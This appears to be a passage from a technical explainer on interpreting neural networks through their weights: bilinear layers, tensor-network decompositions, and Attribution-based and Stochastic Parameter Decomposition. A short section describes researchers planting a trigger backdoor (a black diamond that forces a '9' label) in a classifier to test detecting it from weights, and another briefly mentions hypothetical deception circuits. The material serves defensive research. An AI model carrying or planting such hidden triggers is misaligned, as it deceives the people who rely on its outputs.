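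Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a task with a known answer, from a public interpretability challenge. The network had to label an image "true" if it resembled one particular handwritten 1 or the negative of that image, with light and dark swapped. The decomposition gave one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed this similarity. The task suits the method unusually well, since a squared dot product is the same for an image and its negative. Pearce and colleagues also had to train their own bilinear network, because the method doesn't work on the challenge's ordinary network.

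The pictures are easier to read if training adds random noise to the images. Without noise, the eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image that are almost never active, a sign of overfitting. Reading eigenvectors one at a time can also mislead. In the first paper, the three images that most strongly activated the leading eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expected a negative eigenvector, which detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image, to cancel this response.

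The strongest evidence that the network uses these patterns comes from adversarial masks, which cause misclassification when added to an image. Pearce and colleagues took ten leading positive eigenvectors and calculated, for each, a mask whose dot product is 1 with that eigenvector and 0 with the other nine. They did this because eigenvectors for different digits overlap, which would make adding an eigenvector itself a crude attack. The calculation uses only the weights and requires no training or runs of the network. Masks for the digit 3 looked nothing like a 3, yet they lowered accuracy far more than randomly shuffled masks did and shifted the network's answers towards 3. In a network trained without noise, masks confined to the rarely used edge pixels also worked, which confirmed that the overfitting visible in the eigenvectors affected the network's answers.

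### Language models

In a language model with one layer, the unembedding matrix supplies the output directions. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg trained such a model on simple children's stories and examined the direction for "swim", after subtracting the average direction of nine other verbs to remove what verbs have in common. One positive eigenvector responded when the subject was an aquatic animal, and a negative one responded to water that people don't swim in, such as rain and puddles. The leading positive eigenvector mixed two contexts, "love to", which a verb can follow, and putting on clothes, where "swim" can be the start of "swimsuit".

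The middle layers of deeper models have no ready-made output directions, so Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders. This part of the analysis therefore depends on data as well as weights. In a six-layer model trained on the same kind of stories, they found a feature that makes positive words such as "good" more likely after a negation. Its interaction matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. The AND gate above has nearly the same structure, and this feature works in a similar way. Features that predict words such as "bad" interacted strongly with features for "not" and "never", but neither group had much effect alone. The feature therefore becomes active when a negation occurs where the model would otherwise expect a negative word. The two eigenvectors' combined output had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, which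 rose to 0.76 when only cases where the feature was active were counted. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

They also ran a broader test on three models, the largest with 335 million parameters. When a feature was active, its leading eigenvector alone predicted its strength with an average correlation of about 0.65, and two eigenvectors gave most features a correlation above 0.75. That is impressive for two directions out of hundreds, but a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only about 56% of the variance. The simple structure also comes partly from the autoencoder's learned dictionary, not just from the layer's weights. Training an autoencoder for 16 times as long raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

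Pearce and colleagues don't expect eigenvectors to generally represent single concepts, partly because eigenvectors, like singular vectors, have to be perpendicular. They suggest learning a dictionary for the interaction matrices instead. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) builds a dictionary of quadratic features, but it decomposes activations instead of weights.

### Several layers, and attention

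One can repeat the decomposition backwards through a stack of bilinear layers by treating each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction for the first, but the number of eigenvectors soon becomes unmanageable. With 300 dimensions, each output has 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors in a two-layer stack and 27 million in a three-layer stack.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoid this tree by analysing all the layers together. Substituting each layer's quadratic formula into the next gives a polynomial of degree up to $2^L$ for $L$ layers. Its coefficients form a very large tensor, a grid of numbers with more than two indices, which the layers' weights store compactly as a tensor network. Their algorithm first works from input to output, rewriting each layer so that its output directions are perpendicular and equally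 scaled, and moving the remaining factors into the next layer. It then works back from the output, ranking the directions between each pair of layers by their effect on the whole polynomial, and finally removes the lowest-ranked ones.

On a three-layer classifier of house-number photographs, this removed about 70% of the dimensions without loss of accuracy. Decomposing each layer separately gave a very different impression of the same network:

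| Connection, from input to output | Effective dimensions, each layer alone | Effective dimensions, whole network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

Most of what a layer can compute has little effect on the final output, which can't be seen from the layer's own weights. However, this network may have been easy to simplify. Its first two layers were almost linear, since terms involving a constant input made up about 90% of the size of their interaction matrices. Depth also added little accuracy, with a one-layer version reaching 83.8%, compared with 85.4% for three layers.

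Attention needs a further change because the softmax is not a polynomial. Bilinear attention computes two sets of scores with separate query and key matrices, and multiplies them:

$$A_{ij}=(x_i^\top W_{QK}^{(1)}x_j)\,(x_i^\top W_{QK}^{(2)}x_j).$$

The head uses these products directly as attention weights, which don't have to be positive or add up to one. If the MLP layers are also bilinear, almost the entire transformer is a polynomial.

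Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used this to compare networks through their weights. They calculate a cosine similarity between two models' coefficient tensors, adjusted to reflect how similar the models' outputs would be on normally distributed random inputs. In one test, they trained a one-layer classifier of house numbers, then added a backdoor that made it label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They scored each similarity measure by how much higher it was between models on the same side of this change than between models on opposite sides. Comparing outputs on clean images scored 0.09, and comparing the raw weights scored 0.15. The tensor measure scored 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond scored 0.62, but that requires knowing the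 trigger.

Given an earlier version of the model to compare against, this shows that the model has changed and which output the change affects. It doesn't explain how the backdoor works, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they show detection more thoroughly than attribution to components. They also applied the measure to a two-layer attention model trained on ordinary text, where it revealed sharp transitions during training that other measures showed less clearly. The field is still small. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts only three substantive works on interpretability, including the work on bilinear MLPs.

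### The cost of using bilinear layers

The models people want to understand don't have bilinear layers. Developers could adopt them if they didn't make models much worse or slower to train, and for MLP layers the evidence is fairly encouraging. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared layers with equal parameter counts and computation. The bilinear layer reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.648, better than 1.677 for ReLU and slightly worse than 1.636 for SwiGLU, the gated layer in many current models. Pearce and colleagues found that SwiGLU needed 6% less training data to match a bilinear model of about 30 million parameters, but that the two were nearly equal after the same training time.

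*Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) offers a reason why gated layers do well. An ordinary MLP approximates a function with straight pieces, while a gated layer uses quadratic pieces, so in one dimension the gated layer's error falls faster as the layer grows. This explains less about bilinear layers, because a single bilinear layer computes one quadratic function over the whole input space, however many hidden units it has.

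Riggs (2026) trained four language models of about 500 million parameters in *Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant*. Replacing SwiGLU with a bilinear layer made almost no difference, but the model whose attention was also bilinear needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. It had about 10% more parameters too, and the comparison assumed equal speed per step, although the standard attention code ran much faster. Riggs's estimate ranges from 15% worse to 10% better. Smaller bilinear models did much worse, which Riggs attributes to settings tuned for standard attention at that size. None of these experiments was close to the scale of the leading commercial models, where even a modest loss of efficiency would be expensive.

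Converting an existing model avoids training from scratch. SwiGLU's nonlinear function is $z\cdot\text{sigmoid}(\beta z)$ with $\beta=1$, and lowering $\beta$ to zero turns it into $z/2$, which is linear. Pearce and colleagues did this gradually to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, during 400 million tokens of further training, compared with 3 trillion in its original training. The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same text without conversion, and the gap was still shrinking. However, only the MLP layers became bilinear. A similar loss also doesn't show that the converted model works the same way as the original, so explaining the original's behavior would require separate evidence.

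Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, avoid retraining by deriving formulas for the polynomial that best approximates an ordinary MLP or gated layer. They then examine the polynomial's eigenvectors in the same way. Their quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of fully trained networks. The unexplained variance could still matter for particular inputs, so anyone using the approximation has to check it against the original network, as with a transcoder. Parameter decomposition methods instead keep an ordinary network's nonlinear functions and split its weights, but they need data to choose the pieces.

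## Splitting a network's parameters into a sum of components

Singular vectors and eigenvectors come from one matrix or one layer at a time, but a single job may depend on weights in several layers. Braun and colleagues therefore start from the whole network. They put all of its weights into one long list, which turns a network with $N$ weights into a single point $\theta^*$ in an $N$-dimensional parameter space. They then look for vectors $P_1,\dots,P_C$ in that space, called parameter components, that add up to the network:

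$$\theta^*=\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_c.$$

Each component has an entry for every weight, so it can include parts of many neurons, heads and layers. Ideally, each component is a mechanism. Suppose a language model stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Braun and colleagues expect a single vector in parameter space to hold this fact. Changing the weights along that vector should alter the output on inputs that require the fact, and removing the vector should not affect the output on other inputs.

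Even a 2 × 2 matrix can be split exactly into a sum in infinitely many ways, so the choice between sums depends on three criteria. Parameter faithfulness requires the components to sum to the original weights. Minimality requires each input to use as few components as possible. Simplicity requires each component to have a low total rank across all the weight matrices.

Leaving out any of the three criteria allows a useless decomposition. Without simplicity, one component containing the whole network would satisfy the other two. Without minimality, each weight could be its own component, which would count as simple because a matrix with one non-zero entry has rank one. Without parameter faithfulness, the components could be new networks that only imitate the original's behavior, which is the criticism made of transcoders.

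### The shortest description of what an input uses

The argument for these criteria comes from the minimum description length principle, which favours the explanation that takes the fewest bits to write down. Here, the description must include which components the network uses on an input, and how strongly.

Suppose there are 1,024 rank-one components, and recording the strength of one takes 8 bits. Listing all the strengths takes 8,192 bits. If only five components are in use, listing just those five takes 90 bits, because each needs 10 bits to identify it ($2^{10}=1{,}024$) and 8 bits for its strength.

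The same reasoning shows when to merge two rank-one pieces into one rank-two component. If an input uses both pieces, they take 36 bits as separate components but 26 bits as one component, which needs two strengths but only one label. If an input uses only one piece, the merged component still takes 26 bits, compared with 18 for the single piece. Merging therefore saves 10 bits when an input uses both pieces and adds 8 when it uses only one, so it reduces the total number of bits if both are used in more than four-ninths of the cases where at least one is used.

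In general, with $\alpha$ bits per strength and $P_{c,l}$ for the part of component $c$ in weight matrix $l$, the description length is

$$L(x)=\sum_{c\,\text{ in use on }x}\Big(\log_2C+\alpha\sum_l\operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big).$$

The first term rewards using few components and the second rewards low rank. A large $\alpha$ favours dividing the network into small components, while at $\alpha=0$ rank is not penalised, so the whole network becomes one component.

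Braun and colleagues argue that this approach also avoids feature splitting, in which a larger learned dictionary breaks one general feature into many narrow ones. If a layer applies the same linear map to every input, a transcoder can keep reducing its number of active units by learning narrower units. But parameter components have to add up to the map itself, and the shortest description is a single component containing the whole map.

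However, components can sum exactly to the original network's parameters, with only a few needed for each input, and still have nothing to do with how that network works. For example, someone could train a new network for each task the original performs, use the new networks' weights as $P_1$ to $P_{C-1}$, and set the last component to whatever is left over, $P_C=\theta^*-\sum_{c<C}P_c$. The sum would be exact, and each input would need only one component.

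To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues set a stricter condition, mechanistic faithfulness. The output has to survive the removal of unused components, wholly or partly and in any combination. Writing $f(x,\theta)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$,

$$f\Big(x,\sum_cm_cP_c\Big)\approx f(x,\theta^*),$$

where $m_c=1$ for components in use on $x$, and $m_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1 for the others. The leftover component fails this test. If one keeps it but removes some of the new networks, the remaining weights match neither the original nor any of its replacements.

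The condition assumes that mechanisms combine by addition in parameter space, which Braun and colleagues regard as an empirical question for real models. Nobody can check every combination, since there are about $10^{30}$ ways to remove some of 100 unused components and keep the rest. The first method relied on an estimate, and later methods search for the most damaging combinations.

### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

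Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) finds the components by gradient descent, while the original network stays fixed. The components start out random. One loss pulls their sum towards the original weights, where $i$ and $j$ are the row and column of a weight in matrix $l$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{faithfulness}}=\sum_{l,i,j}\Big(\theta^*_{l,i,j}-\sum_cP_{c,l,i,j}\Big)^2.$$

APD then estimates which components matter for an input $x$. It runs the original network and computes the gradient of each output, which gives the rate at which that output would change if each weight changed slightly. Multiplying these rates by a component's own weights and adding up the results estimates how much the output would change without that component. APD combines the estimates for all $d$ outputs into one number, the component's attribution:

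$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(\nabla f_o\cdot P_c\big)^2},$$

where $\nabla f_o$ is the gradient of output $o$ on input $x$.

The next step keeps only the components with the largest attributions. Some inputs need more components than others, so APD sets an average number $k$ and makes the selection over a whole batch of inputs. With $k=1.28$ and 2,048 inputs, for example, it keeps the 2,621 largest attributions wherever they occur. Let $s_c(x)$ be 1 if APD keeps component $c$ on input $x$, and 0 if it doesn't. A second run uses only the kept components, and another loss compares its output with the original:

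$$\mathcal L_{\text{minimality}}=D\Big(f(x,\theta^*),\;f\big(x,\textstyle\sum_cs_c(x)P_c\big)\Big).$$

Here $D$ is a measure of difference such as squared error or KL divergence. Training on this loss makes the kept components better at reproducing the output. This should raise their attributions on similar inputs later, so the components gradually specialise. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also compared activations inside the network, because the components could otherwise reach the right output by a different computation.

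Gradient descent can't minimise rank directly because rank changes in jumps. APD penalises the singular values $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ of the kept components instead:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{simplicity}}=\sum_cs_c(x)\sum_{l,m}\lambda_{c,l,m}^{\,p},\qquad 0<p\le1.$$

Two matrices whose squared weights have the same total can have different penalties. At $p=0.9$, the penalty is 1 for a matrix with singular values 1 and 0, and about 1.46 for one with singular values 0.71 and 0.71, so training favours the matrix of rank one. Calculating singular values at every step would be slow, so APD stores each matrix as a sum of outer products $u_mv_m^\top$ and uses the product of the two vectors' lengths in place of each singular value.

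The total loss is $\mathcal L_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta\mathcal L_{\text{minimality}}+\alpha\mathcal L_{\text{simplicity}}$. Researchers have to choose $\alpha$, $\beta$, $p$, $k$ and the number of components in advance.

### Toy networks with known parts

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose correct decomposition they thought they knew. The simplest was the superposition model of Elhage and colleagues, in which a matrix $W$ compresses features into fewer dimensions and its transpose, followed by a ReLU, recovers them. If one feature is active, only its own column of $W$ matters, so a good decomposition should split $W$ into its columns.

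APD recovered the weight columns of a network with five features in two dimensions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 between the learned columns and the originals. In a network with 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996. A singular value decomposition would have given only two pieces for the first network and ten for the second. However, APD's learned columns were too short, at 0.89 times their original length in the first network and 0.94 times in the second.

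Another network had to compute more functions than it had neurons. It received 100 numbers between −1 and 1, each zero 99% of the time, and was trained to return $x_i+\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each. A fixed random matrix wrote the inputs into a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, a single MLP layer with 50 neurons acted on the stream, and the transpose of the matrix read out the answers. The network could have computed 50 functions perfectly, using one neuron for each, and ignored the rest. The trained network had a lower error than this solution would have had. It treated all 100 inputs about equally and spread each function over several neurons. For an input of 1, it returned about 1.6 instead of 2.

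Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 components, because some stop responding to any input during training. APD learned a component for each of the 100 functions, and these components used much the same neurons as the original network. The researchers then removed half of the components at random. The error stayed fairly low if the components for the active inputs were kept, and rose sharply otherwise. However, some components also held part of a second function, so removing an apparently unrelated component sometimes caused a large error.

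Dividing the 50 neurons between two layers gave similar results. APD found components that spanned both layers, which methods limited to one matrix can't find, although more of them mixed two functions. APD had much more trouble with a hand-built network that adds up four trigonometric curves, each approximated by ten neurons and switched on by its own input. Small changes in the settings led to very different decompositions. Even in the example Braun and colleagues show, which they say they cherry-picked, some weights ended up in the wrong component.

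### The dispute over compressed computation

A network can in principle compute more functions than it has neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) constructs a one-layer MLP that uses superposition to approximate the AND of every pair of its inputs. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit) proves that, for a broad class of problems, such networks need at least on the order of $\sqrt{m\log m}$ neurons and $m\log m$ weights to compute $m$ functions. These limits allow far more functions than neurons but not more functions than weights, which fits the idea of looking for mechanisms in parameter space.

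A trained network may use a different solution from those in the theory. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studied the task of computing every pairwise AND and found that training produced a dense circuit, which spread each computation over as many neurons as possible.

It is doubtful that the 50-neuron network of Braun and colleagues computes in superposition. Computation in superposition depends on inputs being sparse, and they were unsure how far their network did, so they called the phenomenon "compressed computation" instead. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation for the network's low error, which they first published in a 2025 forum post of the same title.

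Their explanation starts from the random matrix $W_E$ that writes the inputs into the residual stream. If $g(x)$ is the contribution of the MLP layer, the network's output is

$$W_E^\top W_E\,x+g(x).$$

If $W_E^\top W_E$ were exactly the identity matrix, the first term would supply $x$, and the MLP layer would only have to compute the 100 ReLUs. But the columns of a random matrix overlap slightly. The MLP layer therefore has to learn

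$$g(x)=\text{ReLU}(x)+Mx,\qquad M=I-W_E^\top W_E,$$

where $M$ mixes small amounts of the other inputs into each answer.

Bhagat and colleagues trained the MLP layer directly on this target, which let them change $M$. Their baseline was a network that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the other 50. An ignored function has an average squared error of $\tfrac12\int_0^1x^2\,dx=\tfrac16$ when its input is active, so the average over all 100 functions is $\tfrac1{12}$, or about 0.083.

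The trained network beat this baseline on sparse inputs when the target included $M$, but not when $M$ was set to zero. Random matrices also worked as $M$, and larger ones lowered the error further, up to a point. When Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with $M$ and trained it further on clean targets, its error went straight back to the baseline. This suggests that $M$ does more than help training find a solution that would also work without it.

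The weights also suggest that the neurons mainly use $M$, since they read and write mostly within the 50 dimensions where $M$ has positive eigenvalues. This explanation is incomplete, because a network built by hand from $M$ showed a similar pattern of errors but had a higher error than the trained network. Bhagat and colleagues also did not work out how well a 50-function network could do if adjusted to targets that include $M$. The result for clean targets, which is the strongest evidence against the original interpretation, doesn't depend on that calculation.

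This weakens APD's results on the one-layer and two-layer versions of the task, but not the superposition result. APD still found components that resemble how the network handles each input. But if the network gains its advantage by approximating a mixture of inputs, 100 separate ReLU functions may not be the correct decomposition.

A change to the training loss may produce the intended kind of network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a version of the model on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Doubling an error then multiplies its contribution to the loss by 16 instead of four, which heavily penalizes ignoring half of the functions.

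*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes the resulting solution as a code in which each input activates its own small set of neurons and a linear map recovers the answers from them. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the learned codes with simple hand-designed ones, the loss was only 1.1 to 1.2 times that of the trained model. This is good evidence that the description captures most of what the network learned, and it makes the new model a better test for parameter decomposition than the old one.

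### Parts that are always in use

APD's criteria can separate two mechanisms only if some inputs use one without the other. Daniel Filan illustrated this with a car when he interviewed Lee Sharkey, one of APD's creators, in AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. The steering wheel and the speedometer are different parts, but both are active whenever the car is moving. Merging them reduces the description length, because one label is shorter than two. Sharkey agreed that finding all the distinct mechanisms requires inputs varied enough to tell them apart.

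Merging is sometimes correct. If a network rotates its activations in the same way on every input, no input needs only part of the rotation, and Sharkey would want APD to keep it as one component. Merging is a problem when several unrelated computations are always active.

This assumption drew criticism again in May 2026, when Bushnaq and colleagues published a later form of parameter decomposition and applied it to a language model. In the online discussion, one reader objected that the most important circuits are probably useful on many tokens. Circuits for deceiving people, or for steering a story towards a happy ending, might be active on one in 10,000 tokens of ordinary training text, but much more often in the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. The reader doubted that transformers are very sparse, but thought that small ones might still have sparse explanations.

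One of the paper's authors replied that the method can find components that the model uses on nearly every token. For example, it represented an attention layer's general tendency to attend to the previous token with just two rank-one components, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix. The author conceded that many circuits in the same layer would be hard for the method to separate if the model used all of them at every position of every text. Circuits that are active often, but not always, should be separable in theory because separating them lowers the training loss. The author did not know whether the current method could separate them under realistic conditions.

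The reply answers the objection for a single circuit that is always active, but not for a layer full of such circuits. It is not yet known how common such layers are. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to reproduce verb agreement, which suggests that a narrow behaviour can depend on few parts. But they measured a choice between two verb forms, whereas a decomposition of the whole network has to preserve the network's predictions for every possible next token.

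### Memory, settings and shrunken weights

APD is impractical for large models because every component has as many weights as the whole network. For GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, storing 1,000 components would take 124 billion numbers. If the number of mechanisms grows in proportion to the number of weights, the memory needed grows with the square of the network's size.

The results also depend heavily on $k$. In the compressed-computation task, an average of one input out of 100 is active at a time, which suggests $k=1$, but some batches have more active inputs than that. APD then has too few components for the batch, which favors putting two functions into one component. Braun and colleagues used $k=1.28$ so that batches would almost never have too few components. Most batches then had more components than they needed, and APD spread some functions over several of them. Lowering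 $k$ to 1 reduced the spreading but produced more components with two complete functions.

Sharkey told AXRP that his team chose $k$ by searching for values that gave the known mechanisms, which is impossible for a network that nobody understands yet. The results also depended on the weights of the loss terms, and the weight on simplicity ranged from 0.7 to 20 across the experiments. Even with the description-length argument, someone still has to decide how much error to accept and how strongly to favour simple components.

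The spare components also caused much of the shrinkage in the compressed-computation task. Since the components must sum to the original weights, whatever is missing from one appears in others. Braun and colleagues suspect that shrinkage in the superposition model comes from a conflict between reproducing the output and keeping the components simple, which interference between features makes worse. Shrinkage matters for editing because removing a component that holds 89% of a feature's column leaves a weak copy of the feature behind.

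Gradient-based attributions can also miss important components, because they measure the effect of a small change while ablation makes a large one. Suppose an attention head gives one position a score of 10 and another a score of 0, so the first gets almost all the attention. If one component supplies the whole score of 10, the gradient-based estimate is that removing it would lower the first position's attention weight by about 0.0005. Removing it would actually lower the weight from nearly 1 to 0.5.

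Restricting each component to rank one in every layer helped with several of these problems. In the two-layer compressed-computation task, it prevented components from holding two complete functions and almost eliminated the spreading, even at $k=1.28$. It also saves memory, since a rank-one piece of a 768 × 768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers to store instead of 589,824.

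## Learning which rank-one pieces each input needs

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) needs as much memory for every component as for the whole network, and someone has to guess in advance how many components an input uses. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both requirements. Their method, SPD, writes each weight matrix $W^l$ as a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

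$$W^l\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}u^l_c\,(v^l_c)^\top.$$

Each subcomponent reads along $v^l_c$ and writes along $u^l_c$. The number of subcomponents can exceed the matrix's rank. Storing 1,000 subcomponents of a 768 × 768 matrix takes 2.6 times as many numbers as storing the matrix, compared with 1,000 times for APD.

A subcomponent covers one direction in one matrix, so a larger mechanism appears as a group of subcomponents that the same inputs need. Bushnaq and colleagues planned to merge such groups into full parameter components afterwards. They had no general procedure for this, but in their toy models they knew the right groups in advance.

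### Predicting what an input needs

SPD gives every subcomponent a causal importance $g$ on each input, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the subcomponent can shrink without changing the output. If $g=0.3$, any size from 30% to 100% of the original should work. If $g=1$, the subcomponent has to stay whole, and if $g=0$, the network can do without it. The number that multiplies a subcomponent in a test is its mask:

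$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,\qquad 0\le r\le1.$$

Each subcomponent has its own $r$, and the output should stay the same for every choice of these values. This is the mechanistic faithfulness condition again, with a learned lower limit instead of a division into used and unused components.

Measuring $g$ directly would take too many runs, so SPD trains a small MLP for each subcomponent to predict it. The MLP's only input is the number $v\cdot a$, where $a$ is the activation vector that the matrix receives in the original network. In most of the toy models, the MLP had 16 hidden neurons and therefore 49 parameters. SPD clips the MLP's output to between 0 and 1. Clipping normally removes the gradient outside that range, which could leave an importance stuck at 0 or 1, so SPD keeps a slight slope there during training.

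### Four losses

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance networks together. The faithfulness loss is the same as APD's, except that it averages the squared differences over all the weights instead of adding them up. The minimality loss is new and penalises importance:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{minimality}}=\sum_{l,c}g^l_c(x)^p,\qquad p>0.$$

The stochastic reconstruction loss draws every $r$ at random between 0 and 1, builds masked matrices $W'$, and compares the masked network's output with the original:

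$$\mathcal L_{\text{stochastic}}=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}D\Big(f\big(x,W'(r^{(s)})\big),\,f(x,W)\Big).$$

As in APD, $D$ measures the difference between the outputs, and $S$ is the number of random draws. One draw per training step was enough. Since this loss masks every matrix at once, it can be noisy. The layerwise loss therefore masks one of the $L$ matrices at a time and leaves the others whole:

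$$\mathcal L_{\text{layerwise}}=\frac1{LS}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{s=1}^{S}D\Big(f\big(x,W^1,\dots,W'^{\,l}(r^{(s)}),\dots,W^L\big),\,f(x,W)\Big).$$

The total loss is a weighted sum of the four.

### One training step

Suppose SPD has nearly found the right split of the matrix that reads three colours from two neurons, whose output goes through a ReLU. There is one subcomponent for each row, but the green one is still 10% too short. The input is pure green, so the correct output is $(0,1,0)$. The importances and random numbers below are invented.

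| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation $v\cdot a$ | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Importance $g$ | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Random number $r$ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Mask $m$ | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.7 |
| Masked reading | −0.3 | 0.846 | −0.35 |
| After the ReLU | 0 | 0.846 | 0 |

The squared error of the output is $(1-0.846)^2\approx0.024$. Lengthening the green subcomponent would reduce it, and so would raising green's importance, which would keep its mask closer to 1. Lengthening the subcomponent would also reduce the faithfulness loss, which is $0.01/6\approx0.0017$ here and is the same for every input because it depends only on the weights.

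With $p=1$, the minimality loss is $0.2+0.9+0=1.1$, and lowering any importance would reduce it. Red's importance can fall to zero without affecting the output, because the ReLU removes the negative red reading whatever the mask is. Lowering green's importance, however, makes the output worse.

In the full network, SPD would also split the matrix that encodes the colours. The stochastic loss would then mask both matrices, and an error in the output could come from either. The layerwise loss separates these two sources of error by masking the encoding matrix in one run and the decoding matrix in another.

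The weight $\beta$ on minimality determines green's importance, $g$. Once the green subcomponent has the right length, the average squared error on this input is $(1-g)^2/3$. Adding the penalty $\beta g$ gives a minimum at $g=1-\tfrac32\beta$. If $\beta=0.003$, green's importance is 0.9955. If $\beta=0.3$, it is 0.55, and the masked network often returns too little green.

In a sparse autoencoder, an exponent $p$ above 1 would encourage needless splitting. At $p=2$, one unit with an activation of 1 incurs a penalty of 1, while two identical units with activations of ½ incur a total penalty of ½. In SPD, splitting a subcomponent doubles the penalty, because both halves are necessary and each has an importance near 1.

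### What the random masks do

Suppose the next input is pure blue, but blue's importance network wrongly predicts 0. If the mask always equalled the importance, the blue subcomponent would be multiplied by zero. Small changes to its $u$ and $v$ would have no effect on the output, so the reconstruction losses couldn't improve them. With a random mask of 0.7, the blue reading is 0.7 instead of 1, so the gradient can correct the subcomponent's weights, and it also favours a higher importance. In APD, the components outside the top $k$ received no such correction.

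Random masks also reveal subcomponents that cancel each other. If one adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, so both could seem unimportant if they were tested only by removing them completely. Independent random masks usually scale the two by different amounts, so they no longer cancel exactly. The remaining difference has an average squared size of ⅙, which the reconstruction loss penalises.

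However, random draws rarely produce extreme combinations. With 50 unimportant subcomponents, all 50 masks fall below one half in only about one draw in $10^{15}$. A decomposition can therefore do well on this loss and still fail for some combination of masks. For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues added deliberately damaging masks in their 2026 work on a language model.

### Results on networks with known parts

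Bushnaq and colleagues first repeated APD's experiments on the toy model of superposition, where the correct subcomponents are the columns of the weight matrix. They also made a harder version by inserting an identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, between the compression and recovery of the features. The table shows how closely the learned columns matched the originals in direction (average cosine similarity) and length (1 means no shrinkage).

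| Network | Direction, APD | Direction, SPD | Length, APD | Length, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 5 in 2, with identity | failed | 1.000 | failed | 0.99 |
| 40 in 10, with identity | failed | 1.000 | failed | 1.03 |

On the original networks, SPD mainly improves on APD's lengths, since APD's directions were already good. SPD avoids the shrinkage because its subcomponents are rank-one from the start and need no simplicity loss. It penalises importance instead, and an importance slightly below 1 only means that the network still works with a slightly smaller subcomponent, so the subcomponent itself can keep its full length.

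SPD also left spare subcomponents unused. In the smallest network, five of the 20 subcomponents available for the matrix learned one column each, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

The identity matrix tests whether SPD avoids feature splitting. In the smaller network, five features pass through a 2 × 2 identity matrix, and a transcoder could learn a separate unit for each. There is even an exact way to write the matrix as five rank-one pieces, one for each feature. If the feature directions $f_1,\dots,f_5$ form a regular pentagon and have length one,

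$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\frac25\sum_{i=1}^{5}f_if_i^\top.$$

But the first piece alone turns $f_1$ into $0.4f_1$. The other four pieces supply the rest of the output, so this decomposition needs all five even when only one feature is active. A different decomposition needs only two pieces for any input, and SPD found two. The directions of the two pieces are arbitrary, because only their sum matters.

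The explainer *making sense of parameter space decomposition* gives the example of a network that represents the time of day as an angle. Adding three hours then rotates the angle by 45 degrees, and two rank-one pieces can carry out this rotation for every time of day.

### A disagreement about the output matrix

APD and SPD gave different decompositions of the compressed-computation network, in which 50 neurons approximate 100 ReLU functions. Both split the MLP layer's input matrix into 100 pieces, one for each function, and SPD's pieces connected to the neurons with almost the same weights as in the original network. APD also split the output matrix into about 100 pieces, but SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that inputs tended to need together, in effect a single rank-50 component.

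Bushnaq and colleagues think, with good reason, that SPD is right and that APD's answer came from a poor choice of $k$. The 100 functions produce 100 patterns of activity over only 50 neurons, so the patterns overlap. In the superposition model, a ReLU removes much of the interference this causes, but nothing nonlinear follows this output matrix. Removing a subcomponent meant for one function would therefore change the answers for others.

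But SPD's decomposition also depends on its settings. When the weight on minimality was too high, SPD also split the output matrix into about one piece per function. The importances then fell far below 1 and the reconstruction error rose, so a researcher could have noticed the problem without knowing the correct decomposition. When the weight was too low, a single input needed many subcomponents of the input matrix.

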